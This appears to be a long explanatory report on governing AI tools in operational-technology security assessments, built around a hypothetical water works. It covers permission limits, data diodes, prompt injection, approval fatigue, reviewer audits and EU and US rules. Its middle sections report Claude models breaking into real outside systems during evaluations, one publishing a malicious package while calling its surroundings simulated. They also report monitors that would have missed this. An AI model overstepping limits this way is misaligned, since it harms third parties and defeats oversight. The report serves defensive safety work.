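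Permission to read copies and propose changes is enough for nearly all of an assessment. Permission to act within fixed bounds is for AI that runs equipment. An assessment tool should not have that permission, but could get it by accident if an engineer gives the tool a borrowed administrator account.

Read-only access is harder to arrange in a plant than in an office. Many old controllers have no user accounts, so any computer that can reach them can also change their settings. The water works therefore has to enforce the limit with a filter between the AI and the controller. Modbus, a common industrial protocol, uses different codes for reading and writing values, so the filter can allow reads and block writes.

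### Moving data out of the plant

CISA and its partners, in their joint guidance of December 2025, favour designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no standing access to the plant's network. A computer inside that network starts every transfer. At the water works, it could send the day's sensor readings, alarm log and device settings to a staging server at 2 a.m., and the AI would read them there. The firewall refuses all connections from outside, so an attacker who breaks into the AI's computer doesn't get a route to the pumps.

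A data diode, which is hardware that passes data in only one direction, makes the separation stronger. It typically has a light transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other, so a configuration mistake can't open a path back into the plant, as it can with a firewall. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), co-written with four other US departments and agencies, includes diodes among the tools for separating plant networks. The guide warns that people can bridge networks they believe are isolated, so somebody has to keep checking the separation.

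The AI sometimes needs more recent data than the nightly copy contains. In a brokered design, it requests a value, such as the level in tank 3, from an intermediate server. The server checks that the AI may see the value, reads it from the controller and passes it on. The AI never contacts the controller or learns its password, and the server can limit it to one request a minute. However, an attacker might exploit the server's connection to the plant.

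One-way transfer is also less convenient, because a technician has to export any missing file the AI needs. This might take a day, which is a small delay in an assessment that takes almost six weeks to review.

One-way transfer protects the plant from the AI, but the transferred data can still be stolen. Network diagrams, device lists and control programs stay useful to an attacker for years. CISA and its partners advise operators to avoid sharing sensitive data with AI hosted by outside companies, and to ask vendors whether a product can run on site. The finished assessment needs at least as much protection as the files used to produce it, because it is a ranked list of the plant's weaknesses.

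The files may also contain a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker hides in a document and the AI treats as an instruction. If the AI can only read copies and write a draft, the hidden text can still do harm by distorting the draft, but it can't make the AI shut down equipment such as a pump.

### From recommendation to change

Most plants already have a process for approving changes to equipment, and CISA and its partners suggest putting an AI's recommendations through it. The zero trust guide describes a process in which several people review each change for its engineering, safety, physical fit, effect on operations and maintenance, and a manager then authorises it. Staff also take a full backup of the system immediately before and after making the change.

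Suppose the AI at the water works proposes blocking commands from operator screen 4 to the chlorine controller. An engineer checks that the firewall can block the commands without also blocking the readings. The safety reviewer asks whether anyone uses that screen to stop dosing in an emergency. If the night supervisor does, the change would remove a safeguard to close a security gap. The AI could easily miss this use of the screen, because it may not be documented.

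As with recommendations, the water works should accept change requests only for confirmed findings.

AI that updates control logic, the program that decides when pumps start and valves open, needs more protection because a problem can spread before operators notice it. CISA and its partners suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person must step in. If an AI adjusts chlorine dosing, for example, the controller could stop accepting its changes and call an operator when the chlorine level leaves the normal range of 0.5 to 1 milligram per litre, a second analyser gives a conflicting reading, or staff begin flushing the pipes. Calling the operator when the level passes 1 milligram per litre leaves time to act before it reaches the safety limit of 4.

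The agencies also want a fallback to ordinary automation or manual operation when the AI's performance drops below a set level. For dosing, the old control program would take over. Staff should be able to disconnect an assessment tool at any moment without affecting the water. They should try this once before relying on the tool, because a forgotten connection may otherwise go unnoticed until it fails.

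The most developed example of AI acting within set limits comes from laboratories and factories, not utilities. Anthropic is testing a shared specification, the Model Hardware Standard, that gives each device a driver with simple read and write commands and a file listing what the AI can adjust and the safety limits that apply. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an AI agent used it to develop a controller that restores a laser's exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. A laboratory can tolerate a 0.7% failure rate, but a water works that made one adjustment an hour at that rate would have about 61 failures a year.

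### What the 2026 guidance adds

An AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out with software tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies in five countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. A strict reading would bar an agent from a water works' network diagrams. Yet five months earlier CISA, a co-author, had expected companies to use language models on data exported from plants. The two positions are compatible if the operator treats the files as sensitive and keeps them on a system it controls, but neither document says this explicitly.

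The agencies recommend giving an agent the least access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task ends. The system should also check permission at every request, because checking only at start-up can leave access open after the reason for it has gone.

In one example, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file. An insider without the right to delete security records asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a permission gets a program that has it to act for them. At a water works, a contractor who may not scan the network could ask the AI to scan it. The AI's access in any session should therefore be no wider than the access of the person instructing it.

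The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions require approval. An agent that decides when to ask must first judge how dangerous its action is, and models can badly underrate hazards. The agencies also say that agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give dozens of recommendations without ranking them by cost, and some, such as cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code, are beyond a small utility. CISA is more practical about old equipment. If a controller can't verify who is connecting to it, the operator can put it behind a jump host, a well-protected computer that is the only way in from outside. People log in there with a second proof of identity and get access for a limited time. The zero trust guide also says that these controls must never lock operators out in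 an emergency, and that people must get temporary access promptly. Otherwise staff will find an unofficial way in, which is worse than the arrangement the controls replaced.

### Permissions at the water works

The water works can fit its rules for the assessment tool into one table.

| Action | Permission | How the water works enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read copied drawings and maintenance records | Allowed | Staff remove passwords and copy the files to the AI's computer |
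| Read copied network recordings | Allowed | One-way transfer out of the plant |
| Read live sensor values | Allowed for listed values | Read-only account on the server in the middle, one request a minute |
| Add draft findings to the claim register | Allowed | The account can add entries but can't change a status or delete anything |
| Request a configuration change | Allowed for confirmed findings | The account can open a request but can't approve it |
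| Scan a device actively | Only with the control engineer's approval, in a maintenance window | The jump host passes one approved command to one address, for up to an hour |
| Change a device's configuration | Barred | The jump host blocks every command that writes |
| Start or stop equipment | Barred | Same block |
| Use the internet | Barred, except to reach the model | The firewall blocks every other address |
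| Change its own permissions | Barred | Only the control engineer can edit them |

Active scanning needs the most care because a query can freeze an old controller. Suppose device 214 sent nothing during the network recording and a technician can't read its label. The AI drafts a request with the address, the exact command and the reason. The technician tries the command on a spare of the same type as they think the device is, and the control engineer approves the request for 10 a.m. on Tuesday, when the shift supervisor can run the nearby pump by hand. The site is empty after 10 p.m., so the scan happens during the day even though a night-time window would disturb fewer customers. The AI's access ends at 11 a.m., whether or not it has finished.

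For a job that queries 12 devices, the jump host can allow one query every ten minutes. The job then takes two hours instead of a few seconds, but if the first query stops a pump, staff have ten minutes to notice and cancel the rest.

### Acting freely on a replica

Some assessments are useful only if the AI can attack a system. The safest way to allow this is to build a copy of the plant for it to attack, one that nobody depends on.

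Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used an agent called ALOHA, which uses Anthropic's model Claude, to rebuild known cyberattacks. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), a person describes an attack in plain English, and the agent works out the steps and runs them against the target in an isolated, offline environment. The defenders then improve their protection and run the attack again. In a test on a simulated water treatment plant, ALOHA needed three hours for an attack of more than 100 steps. The laboratory estimates that rebuilding such an attack usually takes weeks. It doesn't report a timed comparison with human experts, but even a much smaller time saving would let defenders repeat the test after every repair.

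Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a run in which a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and the model, Claude Sonnet 4, switched to another known method without being asked. This improves a test on a replica, because a real attacker would also try something else. On a live network, the same behavior could take the AI past a limit that the operator had relied on. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and Anthropic expects newer models to be more resourceful.

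A replica can only reveal weaknesses that its builders copied, so attacking it won't reveal a forgotten modem in the real plant. The water works could build a small replica from a spare controller, an operator screen and a simulated tank, and then have a technician check whether the real equipment has the weaknesses the AI found.

### Simulations connected to real systems

A test that depends on isolation is safe only if the isolation works. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

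The models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. One recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Another stopped when it realised its mistake, though in most reruns from the same point it carried on. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of this test with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

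In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. By September, the company had changed its explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had acted recklessly. It also said it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said it believed.

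These cases do not apply directly to a tool that drafts hazard studies, because the models were told to attack, ran without the released products' safeguards and worked for 10 hours or more. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But in a security assessment, an AI is also told to look for ways into a system. In a simulated version of the most serious case, two newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Even 30% is far too high to rely on the model to avoid them.

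The water works therefore has to enforce its limits outside the model, in networks, accounts and hardware that work the same way regardless of the model's reasoning about its situation. A second AI that reads the first one's reasoning is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning would have led them to treat the target as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

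External limits can fail too, as the open internet connection did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor tests as they run. At the water works, a technician can use the AI's computer before each session to try to open an outside website and reach a pump controller. If either attempt succeeds, the session doesn't start. This check takes five minutes and tests the actual connection rather than relying on a network diagram.

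Instructions are still useful as an extra layer. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. It also recommends checking that a task is possible, because agents often look for another way when the intended one is blocked. For example, an AI that must identify all 300 devices from a recording that covers only 240 may look elsewhere for the other 60. Allowing it to answer "unknown" for those devices makes the task possible.

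### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve every action can make each approval almost worthless, even though it seems like the safest arrangement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop looking closely at what they approve. Claude Code is a programming tool that by default asked its users for approval before it ran commands or changed files.

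According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 97% were safe. In a more informative test, reported by the software blog Hyrax, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

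The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but 17% is already very low. Most testers evidently couldn't tell that a command was dangerous, or didn't look, even when they were fresh. Fewer requests would help only if each one explained what the command would do.

An automatic filter blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Although Anthropic published its data to support replacing most approval requests with such a filter, and programmers differ from engineers approving work on a pump, the filter's advantage is large enough to take seriously. But it let through 116 dangerous commands, which is far too many for a chlorine controller.

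The water works can avoid much of the problem by having the tool ask for approval rarely. The AI reads copied files without asking, and nobody can approve a configuration change through the tool, so neither generates requests. If the tool asked before opening each of 400 files, the control engineer would see 400 harmless requests before the one to scan a live controller. With the permissions in the table, the scan request may be the only one that day.

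Approving a whole plan instead of separate commands also helps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so they seem to read plans more closely than separate commands, although many may just want a different approach. An engineer who sees all 12 planned queries together can notice that two go to the main pump and its backup, which would be easy to miss in 12 separate requests.

### Widening permissions in stages

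An operator may want to loosen these limits as it gains experience with the tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend doing this gradually and withdrawing access after failures. In a hypothetical pilot, a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

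Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases. The real error rate could still be above zero, because an AI that makes rare mistakes can easily get through 100 cases without one. The sampling formula for draft findings also gives, with the same 95% confidence, the highest error rate p that is compatible with n clean cases:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
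|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 100 clean cases, the AI could still be making a mistake with about one patient in 33, or 3%. After 500, the AI could still be making a mistake with about one in 167. If the physician notices only four out of five errors, the limit after 100 clean cases rises from 3% to 3.7%.

Whether 3% is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake can do. If the clinic's AI can choose only from a short list of mild creams, that restriction probably protects patients more than the count of clean cases does. Reviewing decisions afterwards makes sense when a doctor can phone the patient and change the cream, but not when an action does its harm within seconds, such as a command that closes a main valve.

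The water works could use similar stages for active scans. The control engineer would approve each of the first 100 queries separately, then approve lists of up to 12. Both stages would still require a maintenance window and someone ready at the pump. At 12 queries a month, the first stage would take more than eight months, and 500 queries would take about three and a half years. The vendor would almost certainly have replaced the model by then, and the old model's record would be weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

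A hundred clean queries to modern controllers reveal little about how a 20-year-old one will react, so the water works should count clean queries separately for each type of equipment. Few types would reach 100, and the control engineer would keep approving every query to the rest. Clean scans provide no evidence about configuration changes, so those stay barred however long the record grows. The tool returns to the first stage if a query disturbs equipment or the model changes to a new version.

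## Records, measurements and audits

Stein writes that a signature at the end of an AI workflow "is not the same as substantive human review". An outsider reading the claim register at the water works sees 120 findings, each with a verdict and a name. The register would look much the same if the control engineer had signed them all in one afternoon without reading them.

Real review leaves traces that are hard to produce any other way, such as a test result that appears in none of the AI's source files, a first opinion that contradicts the draft, or a finding that an engineer kept open past the deadline. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, many organisations tend to point to an organisation chart, which is weaker proof. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, a statement of what that person may decide and when they must step in, and a record of what happened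 when the AI behaved abnormally.

### What to record

An auditor can reconstruct a review from eight kinds of record.

| Record | At the water works | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, version, instructions and settings for each draft | Which model wrote which finding |
| Inputs | A copy of every file the AI read | Whether it used the 2019 cable list or the current one |
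| Outputs | The first pass exactly as the AI wrote it | What the draft contained before anyone edited it |
| Separate identity for the AI | Its own account in the claim register | Whether a person or the AI made an entry |
| First judgment | The reviewer's answer, saved before opening a high-consequence finding | Whether the reviewer had a view of their own |
| Changes made | Old and new text, severity and status, with dates | Whether reviewers corrected facts or only wording |
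| Reasons for rejection | The evidence and the decider's name | Whether the evidence could have supported the finding |
| Work not done | Devices nobody reached, searches nobody had time for | What the assessment can't rule out |

In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend keeping timestamped logs of an AI system's inputs and outputs, and identifying the AI in those logs separately from ordinary users and machines. The guidance covers AI inside operational technology, but the reason applies equally to a drafting tool. If the tool uses the control engineer's login, the log will record that the engineer moved finding 57 from high to low, and nobody can tell whether a person made that decision.

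The agencies warn that the reasoning behind an AI's decisions can be hard to trace, which complicates audits. This is less of a problem when the AI drafts an assessment than when it runs pumps. An auditor doesn't need to know why the model wrote that an alarm is disconnected, because a technician can test the alarm.

A reviewer's first judgment is probably the most informative record, but the reviewer can easily fake it by reading the finding before typing an answer. The register can make this harder by hiding each high-consequence finding until the reviewer has saved an answer, and by recording the time automatically. It should also keep the original version of any entry that someone changes, and be copied daily to a system that neither the reviewers nor the AI can edit.

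A record can be complete even if nobody properly reviewed the assessment. Stein points out that a file which merely repeats the AI's reasoning looks like a review but doesn't serve the purpose of one. A hurried reviewer could also ask a language model to write 28 plausible reasons for rejection. For serious findings, the auditor therefore needs at least one piece of evidence from outside the register, such as the work order for a test or the log of who unlocked the cabinet.

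### Measuring the reviewers

Most organisations that monitor an AI tool measure only the tool. Stein proposes also measuring the people who review its findings. He argues that how well they review when a tool is introduced is little guide to how well they will review two years later, when they have got used to it. His measures are how often reviewers accept or modify the AI's findings, how often and how well they document disagreement, how deeply they check, and how many deliberately inserted errors they detect. All of these measures are useful, but any of them can mislead.

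Stein regards a falling modification rate as a possible early sign of automation bias, but the rate also falls when the AI improves. The table compares three situations at the water works, counting only outright rejections as modifications. In each situation, the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true findings.

| Situation | False findings in the draft | Share of them the reviewer catches | Findings accepted | False findings accepted |
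|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 80% | 91.5 (76%) | 6 |
| Better AI, same reviewer | 6 | 80% | 109.5 (91%) | 1.2 |
| Same AI, lazier reviewer | 30 | 20% | 109.5 (91%) | 24 |

With an acceptance rate of 91%, the plant could be acting on one false finding or on 24. Maintenance crews would eventually find out which, because the faults they go to repair would turn out not to exist about 1% of the time in the first case and 22% in the second. But that can take months, and it provides no information about real hazards that the reviewer rejected.

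The modification rate is also easy to manipulate. If managers tell reviewers to modify a fifth of the findings, reviewers can meet the target by rewording sentences. It is better to count only changes to a verdict, severity rating, value or recommended repair, and to set no target.

A count of documented disagreements has similar problems. The count may be low because the draft is good, because nobody is reading it, or because engineers fear trouble with the plant manager if they object. Reading a dozen entries is more useful than counting them. An entry such as "Risk seems overstated" could apply to any finding at any plant, while "Horn sounded at 10:40 when I lowered the float, shift supervisor listening" gives the auditor a time and a witness to ask about.

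The time recorded by the software is an unreliable measure of how thoroughly a reviewer checked the findings. If the register shows 40 verdicts saved within 12 minutes, or 18 seconds each, the reviewer may have signed carelessly, or a technician may have spent two days at the equipment and typed up the results afterwards. A long time may only mean that the file stayed open through lunch. A better measure is the share of findings for which the reviewer added evidence that wasn't in the draft. This should be close to 100% for the 20 high-consequence findings. The auditor still has to look at the evidence, because a photograph of a closed cabinet doesn't show the wiring inside.

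### Seeded errors

Seeded errors avoid the main weakness of the other measures, because the person who plants each mistake in the draft knows the right answer.

At the water works, the operations supervisor could prepare 20 seeded findings from facts that a technician has recently confirmed. For example, if an alarm worked last week, the supervisor would write that it is disconnected. The errors should resemble those found in AI drafts, such as a wrong set-point, a leaking gas cylinder at a site that doses with liquid, or a low rating for a serious hazard. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when.

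Suppose the control engineer catches 16 of the 20 errors, or 80%. With so few errors, luck has a large effect, and any true catch rate within the 95% interval, about 56% to 94%, is reasonably compatible with this result. An engineer who really caught 56% of such errors would score 16 or more only about one time in 40, and one who caught 94% would score 16 or less about as rarely.

The range matters when the team estimates how many false findings are still in the assessment. Suppose the engineer has also rejected 24 real draft findings that technicians then confirmed were false. If those are 80% of the total, there were 30, and the engineer missed six. The engineer would have missed only one or two at one end of the interval and 19 at the other.

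Scores of 80% and 70% are therefore too close to rank two engineers, and a small decline does not prove complacency. If the engineer catches 12 out of 20 the following year, the score falls from 80% to 60%, but someone who steadily catches 70% of seeded errors would show a drop at least that large between two such rounds about one time in nine. If the engineer caught 80 out of 100 errors instead, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

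But seeding more errors means more time spent checking. If the 20 seeded findings have the same mix of consequences as the rest of the draft, checking them takes about 19 hours, almost a week of the two reviewers' time. Checking a hundred would take nearly as long as the whole graded review. The water works could instead seed four or five errors in each assessment and combine the results over several years, as long as the AI and the reviewers stay the same.

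The score also depends heavily on who writes the errors. Schweidtmann's automatic checks on the ammonia plant did far better on faults he wrote with the checks in mind than on faults generated in a separate AI session. A supervisor who writes obvious mistakes will get an inflated score. The errors usually vary in consequence, so 16 out of 20 could come from catching all ten trivial errors but only six of the ten important ones. The works should therefore report the two groups separately.

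A reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 20 false findings added to the draft, so the test needs some findings that the supervisor knows are true, to measure how many the reviewer wrongly rejects. Adding 20 false findings to a draft that already has 30 also raises the false share from 25% to 36%, which is likely to keep reviewers more alert than they would be without the test, because they find errors more often.

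Inserting false findings tests only for errors of commission, in which reviewers accept something wrong. To test for errors of omission, the supervisor can delete a confirmed hazard from the draft and see whether anyone notices. In both cases, somebody must keep a sealed list of the changes and reverse every one before release, and a second person must check that this was done. Otherwise a crew may repair a working pump because a false finding was left in the report.

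### Estimating what nobody found

The team can roughly estimate how many hazards are missing from everybody's list by checking the overlap between two separate searches. Seeded errors don't provide this estimate. The same method was used to compare the AI draft with the supervisor's walk round the plant, but having people do both searches avoids relying on the AI.

Suppose two teams search a pumping station without talking to each other. The first finds 24 hazards and the second finds 20, with 16 in common. The second team found 16 of the first team's 24 hazards, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the hazards, then its 20 are two-thirds of the total:

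24 × 20 / 16 = 30.

Together the teams found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 different hazards, so about two remain.

This assumes that a hazard found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team, but in practice it usually is more likely. Suppose the station has 40 hazards, and ten of them are inside a locked control cabinet that neither team could open. The teams' results cover only the other 30, so the formula still gives 30, and the managers read that two hazards remain when the real number is 12. Partial blind spots also make the estimate too low. If both teams trained at the same company, they will notice the same leaks and overlook the same software settings, so their lists will overlap more than they should.

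The estimate can also be too high. If one team spends most of its time on pumps and the other on electrical equipment, their lists will share few hazards even if together they found nearly all of them.

Matching the hazards can also introduce error. If the auditor concludes that two of the 16 apparent matches were different hazards, 14 matches remain and the estimated total rises to about 34. The teams would then have found 30 different hazards, leaving about four undiscovered instead of two. A different person should do the matching, without knowing which total the managers hope for.

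An estimate of two remaining hazards is therefore closer to a minimum than a forecast. A high estimate is more useful. If the overlap suggests that 15 hazards remain, despite the usual bias toward low estimates, the station clearly needs another search, preferably by people with different training and access to the cabinet.

### The audit, step by step

An audit checks whether the review happened as recorded and whether it worked. At the water works, an audit might cover 30 of the 120 findings and take one person about a week.

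After the works closes the register to changes, the auditor starts by choosing the sample, because the works would naturally choose its best files. The sample includes all of the roughly seven rejected high-consequence findings, since wrongly rejecting a real hazard is the most serious mistake. The auditor picks the other 23 at random from the remaining high, medium and low findings.

Next the auditor traces each finding to its evidence by opening the source, confirming that it supports the finding, and checking that it existed before the reviewer reached a verdict. A reviewer who signed two days before an inspection could not have relied on its results. The auditor should also take five faults from the maintenance log and look for them in the register, because checking only the register's entries cannot reveal faults that are missing from it.

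The auditor then repeats some of the checks, perhaps eight, at the equipment with a technician who took no part in the review. Repeating a check tests whether the recorded result is right, but not whether anybody obtained it honestly. If an engineer wrote "alarm works" for ten alarms without visiting any of them, and nine do work, repeating all ten checks would expose only one wrong result, which could pass for an honest mistake. A cabinet log showing that nobody opened the door that month would be much stronger evidence that the engineer skipped the checks.

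The auditor reads the documents before the interviews to know what to ask, then speaks to each reviewer separately about two or three findings. The auditor asks what the reviewer saw, what would have changed their mind, and which finding they were least sure about. A person who did the work can usually answer the last question at once. Some good technicians explain themselves badly in an office, so it helps to talk beside the equipment. The auditor should also ask how much time the reviewers actually had and compare the answer with the hours the plant manager signed for.

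Finally, the auditor tests the limits of the AI's permissions. Using the tool's own account, the auditor tries to mark a finding as confirmed, open an outside website and log in with a credential that expired the day before. The auditor also tries to send a command to change a setting through the jump host, using a spare controller on a bench rather than one in service. Every attempt should fail. A written policy that forbids these actions is not enough, because the tool may still be able to perform them.

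Stein wants audits to check not only individual findings but also whether the organisation actually carries out its AI-free exercises and whether its notes of disagreement have become boilerplate that reviewers paste in.

### Choosing the auditor

Who should do this depends on what the operator most needs to know.

| Auditor | Does well | Tends to miss | Reasonable timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, from outside the review team | Notices when a record doesn't fit how the plant works | Habits that everyone at the plant shares | Every few months, on a small sample |
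| Third party | Compares the plant with others and can report bad news to the board | Facts that only local staff know, especially on a fixed fee | Once a year, and after a change of model |
| Regulator | Can demand documents and impose consequences | Weak review that still satisfies the written rule | At licensing, on inspection or after an accident |

For a small utility, internal audit is likely to find the most problems for the money, because it can happen often enough to notice a decline. But the control engineer's deputy can't credibly audit the control engineer. Two neighbouring water works could exchange auditors for a week each year, which costs little and brings in someone who understands chlorine dosing and doesn't depend on the same manager. They would need an agreement to protect the registers, which list each plant's weaknesses.

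A regulator's visit is valuable mainly because the operator can't decline it. It shouldn't replace the other two, since regulators rarely visit a plant and some kinds of assessment have no regulator. Regulators also need auditing when they use AI themselves. Stein observes that the US nuclear regulator's human-factors guidance covers applicants' use of automation but not its use by the regulator's own reviewers.

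### When a model change means testing again

Requalification means testing a changed version of a tool before using it, with the same tests that justified relying on the earlier version. It is sensible to requalify a tool after any change that could affect which findings it reports, how it rates them or what it can access.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or version | A draft of an assessment with known answers, and a round of seeded errors |
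| New instructions or retrieval settings | The draft with known answers |
| New kinds of source file | A check of what the tool failed to read |
| New software tools or access | The permission tests |
| Major new equipment at the plant | A full check of the findings about that equipment |
| No change for a year | A round of seeded errors, since the reviewers may have changed |

A corrected spelling in the report template needs none of this.

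Once the team at the water works has settled the 120 findings, it can test the new model by giving it the same files, without the register, and comparing the results. The new draft should report the 12 true high-consequence problems, and ideally also those that the first model missed and people found later. Even if it reports all 12, the new model could still miss up to about 22% of similar problems, by the formula for a run of clean cases. Passing this test therefore justifies continuing with full human review, but not reducing it.

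The seeded errors test the reviewers rather than the model. An engineer who learned to catch one model's invented values may miss a newer model's subtler mistakes.

CISA and its partners advise operators to keep validating AI, and warn that changes in a plant's processes can make a model less accurate even if the model itself hasn't changed. Their idea of a fallback threshold also suits drafting. The water works could decide in advance to keep the old version, or write the draft by hand, if the new one misses any of the 12 known problems. Deciding afterwards is harder because the managers have already paid for the upgrade.

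Some vendors update their models without telling customers. The agencies suggest writing audit provisions into contracts with cloud providers, and an operator can use these provisions to require notice of a new version. The operator can also run a short fixed test at the start of each assessment and compare the model's answers with the stored ones.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on logging and oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The three articles most relevant to audits are *Article 12* (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu), *Article 14* and *Article 26* (both texts from the European Commission).

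Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system works. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

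Six months is far too short a time to keep the records of a safety assessment, since the plant may rely on the assessment for years. The plant should keep them for as long as it uses the assessment. The duty to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias is also modest. In Skitka's experiments, reminders to verify the automated advice had no effect, and none of the three articles requires anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, and even this rule has exceptions.

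The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postpones these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes critical infrastructure. It cites late technical standards as one reason for the changes. Systems already in use by 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which could affect a city-run water works.

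A tool that drafts safety assessments may not count as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, identifies three conditions in them. The AI must be intended as a safety component. It must help run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or a utility that supplies electricity, heating, gas or water. And a national government must have designated its user as a "critical entity" under a separate law. The second condition doesn't include chemical plants, so a tool that drafts hazard studies for them would fall outside this category, however dangerous the chemicals are.

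For a water works, the dispute would be over the term "safety component". Under the 2026 regulation, a component qualifies if it is meant to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, which is arguably the purpose of a hazard study. A component also qualifies if its failure endangers people, and a tool that overlooks a chlorine hazard might do that.

The better argument is probably that a drafting tool that works on copied files is not a safety component under the Act. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that "directly protect the physical integrity" of infrastructure, and a drafting tool protects the plant only if people read its findings and act on them. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include an AI pressure sensor in a water network, but leave out predictive maintenance tools where other safeguards keep working without them. They also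 leave out AI used solely for cybersecurity, which would cover much of an OT security assessment.

The examples leave some cases unclear. A high-risk system and one outside the category both detect anomalies in electricity grid data. The first supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, while the second finds anomalies for an operator to check. The difference seems to be how closely a critical decision depends on the output. By that logic, a drafting tool moves closer to the high-risk category if an operator stops doing its own hazard searches and relies on the AI's list.

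The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). An operator that is unsure whether its system is high-risk can follow the three articles anyway, because logging and named reviewers cost little compared with the assessment and a good internal audit needs both.

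### American rules for federal agencies

The comparable US rules bind federal agencies, not the companies that run plants. In a 2025 memorandum, OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, as quoted in the National Law Review. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact before and during use, train the people who oversee it, and offer remedies or appeals to those it affects.

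An agency can avoid these duties by concluding that a person, rather than the AI, is the principal basis for the decision. FedScoop reports that the NRC listed no high-impact uses. The Energy Department moved two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The department did not answer FedScoop's request for comment.

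Both classifications may be right. The NRC describes its tools as support for staff, and an office assistant that summarises emails is not a safety system. But whether an AI's output is the principal basis for a decision depends on how reviewers use it. If they accept 99% of its conclusions and catch few seeded errors, its output is the principal basis for most of their decisions, whatever the inventory states. Measuring how reviewers perform could therefore show whether a classification is accurate, although the memorandum's test doesn't mention such measures.

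### An audit of 17 risk assessments

The clearest public example of an audit of infrastructure risk assessments is the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It examined 17 assessments that nine lead agencies had written about the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure. The assessments covered 16 sectors, such as water and energy, and one subsector. The audit didn't examine whether AI had helped to write them.

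GAO used federal guidance to list six activities that a sound assessment should include, and checked the list with experts. It then judged whether each assessment addressed each activity fully, partly or not at all. The table shows the results for five of the six activities.

| Activity | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
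| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Identified ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Linked those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

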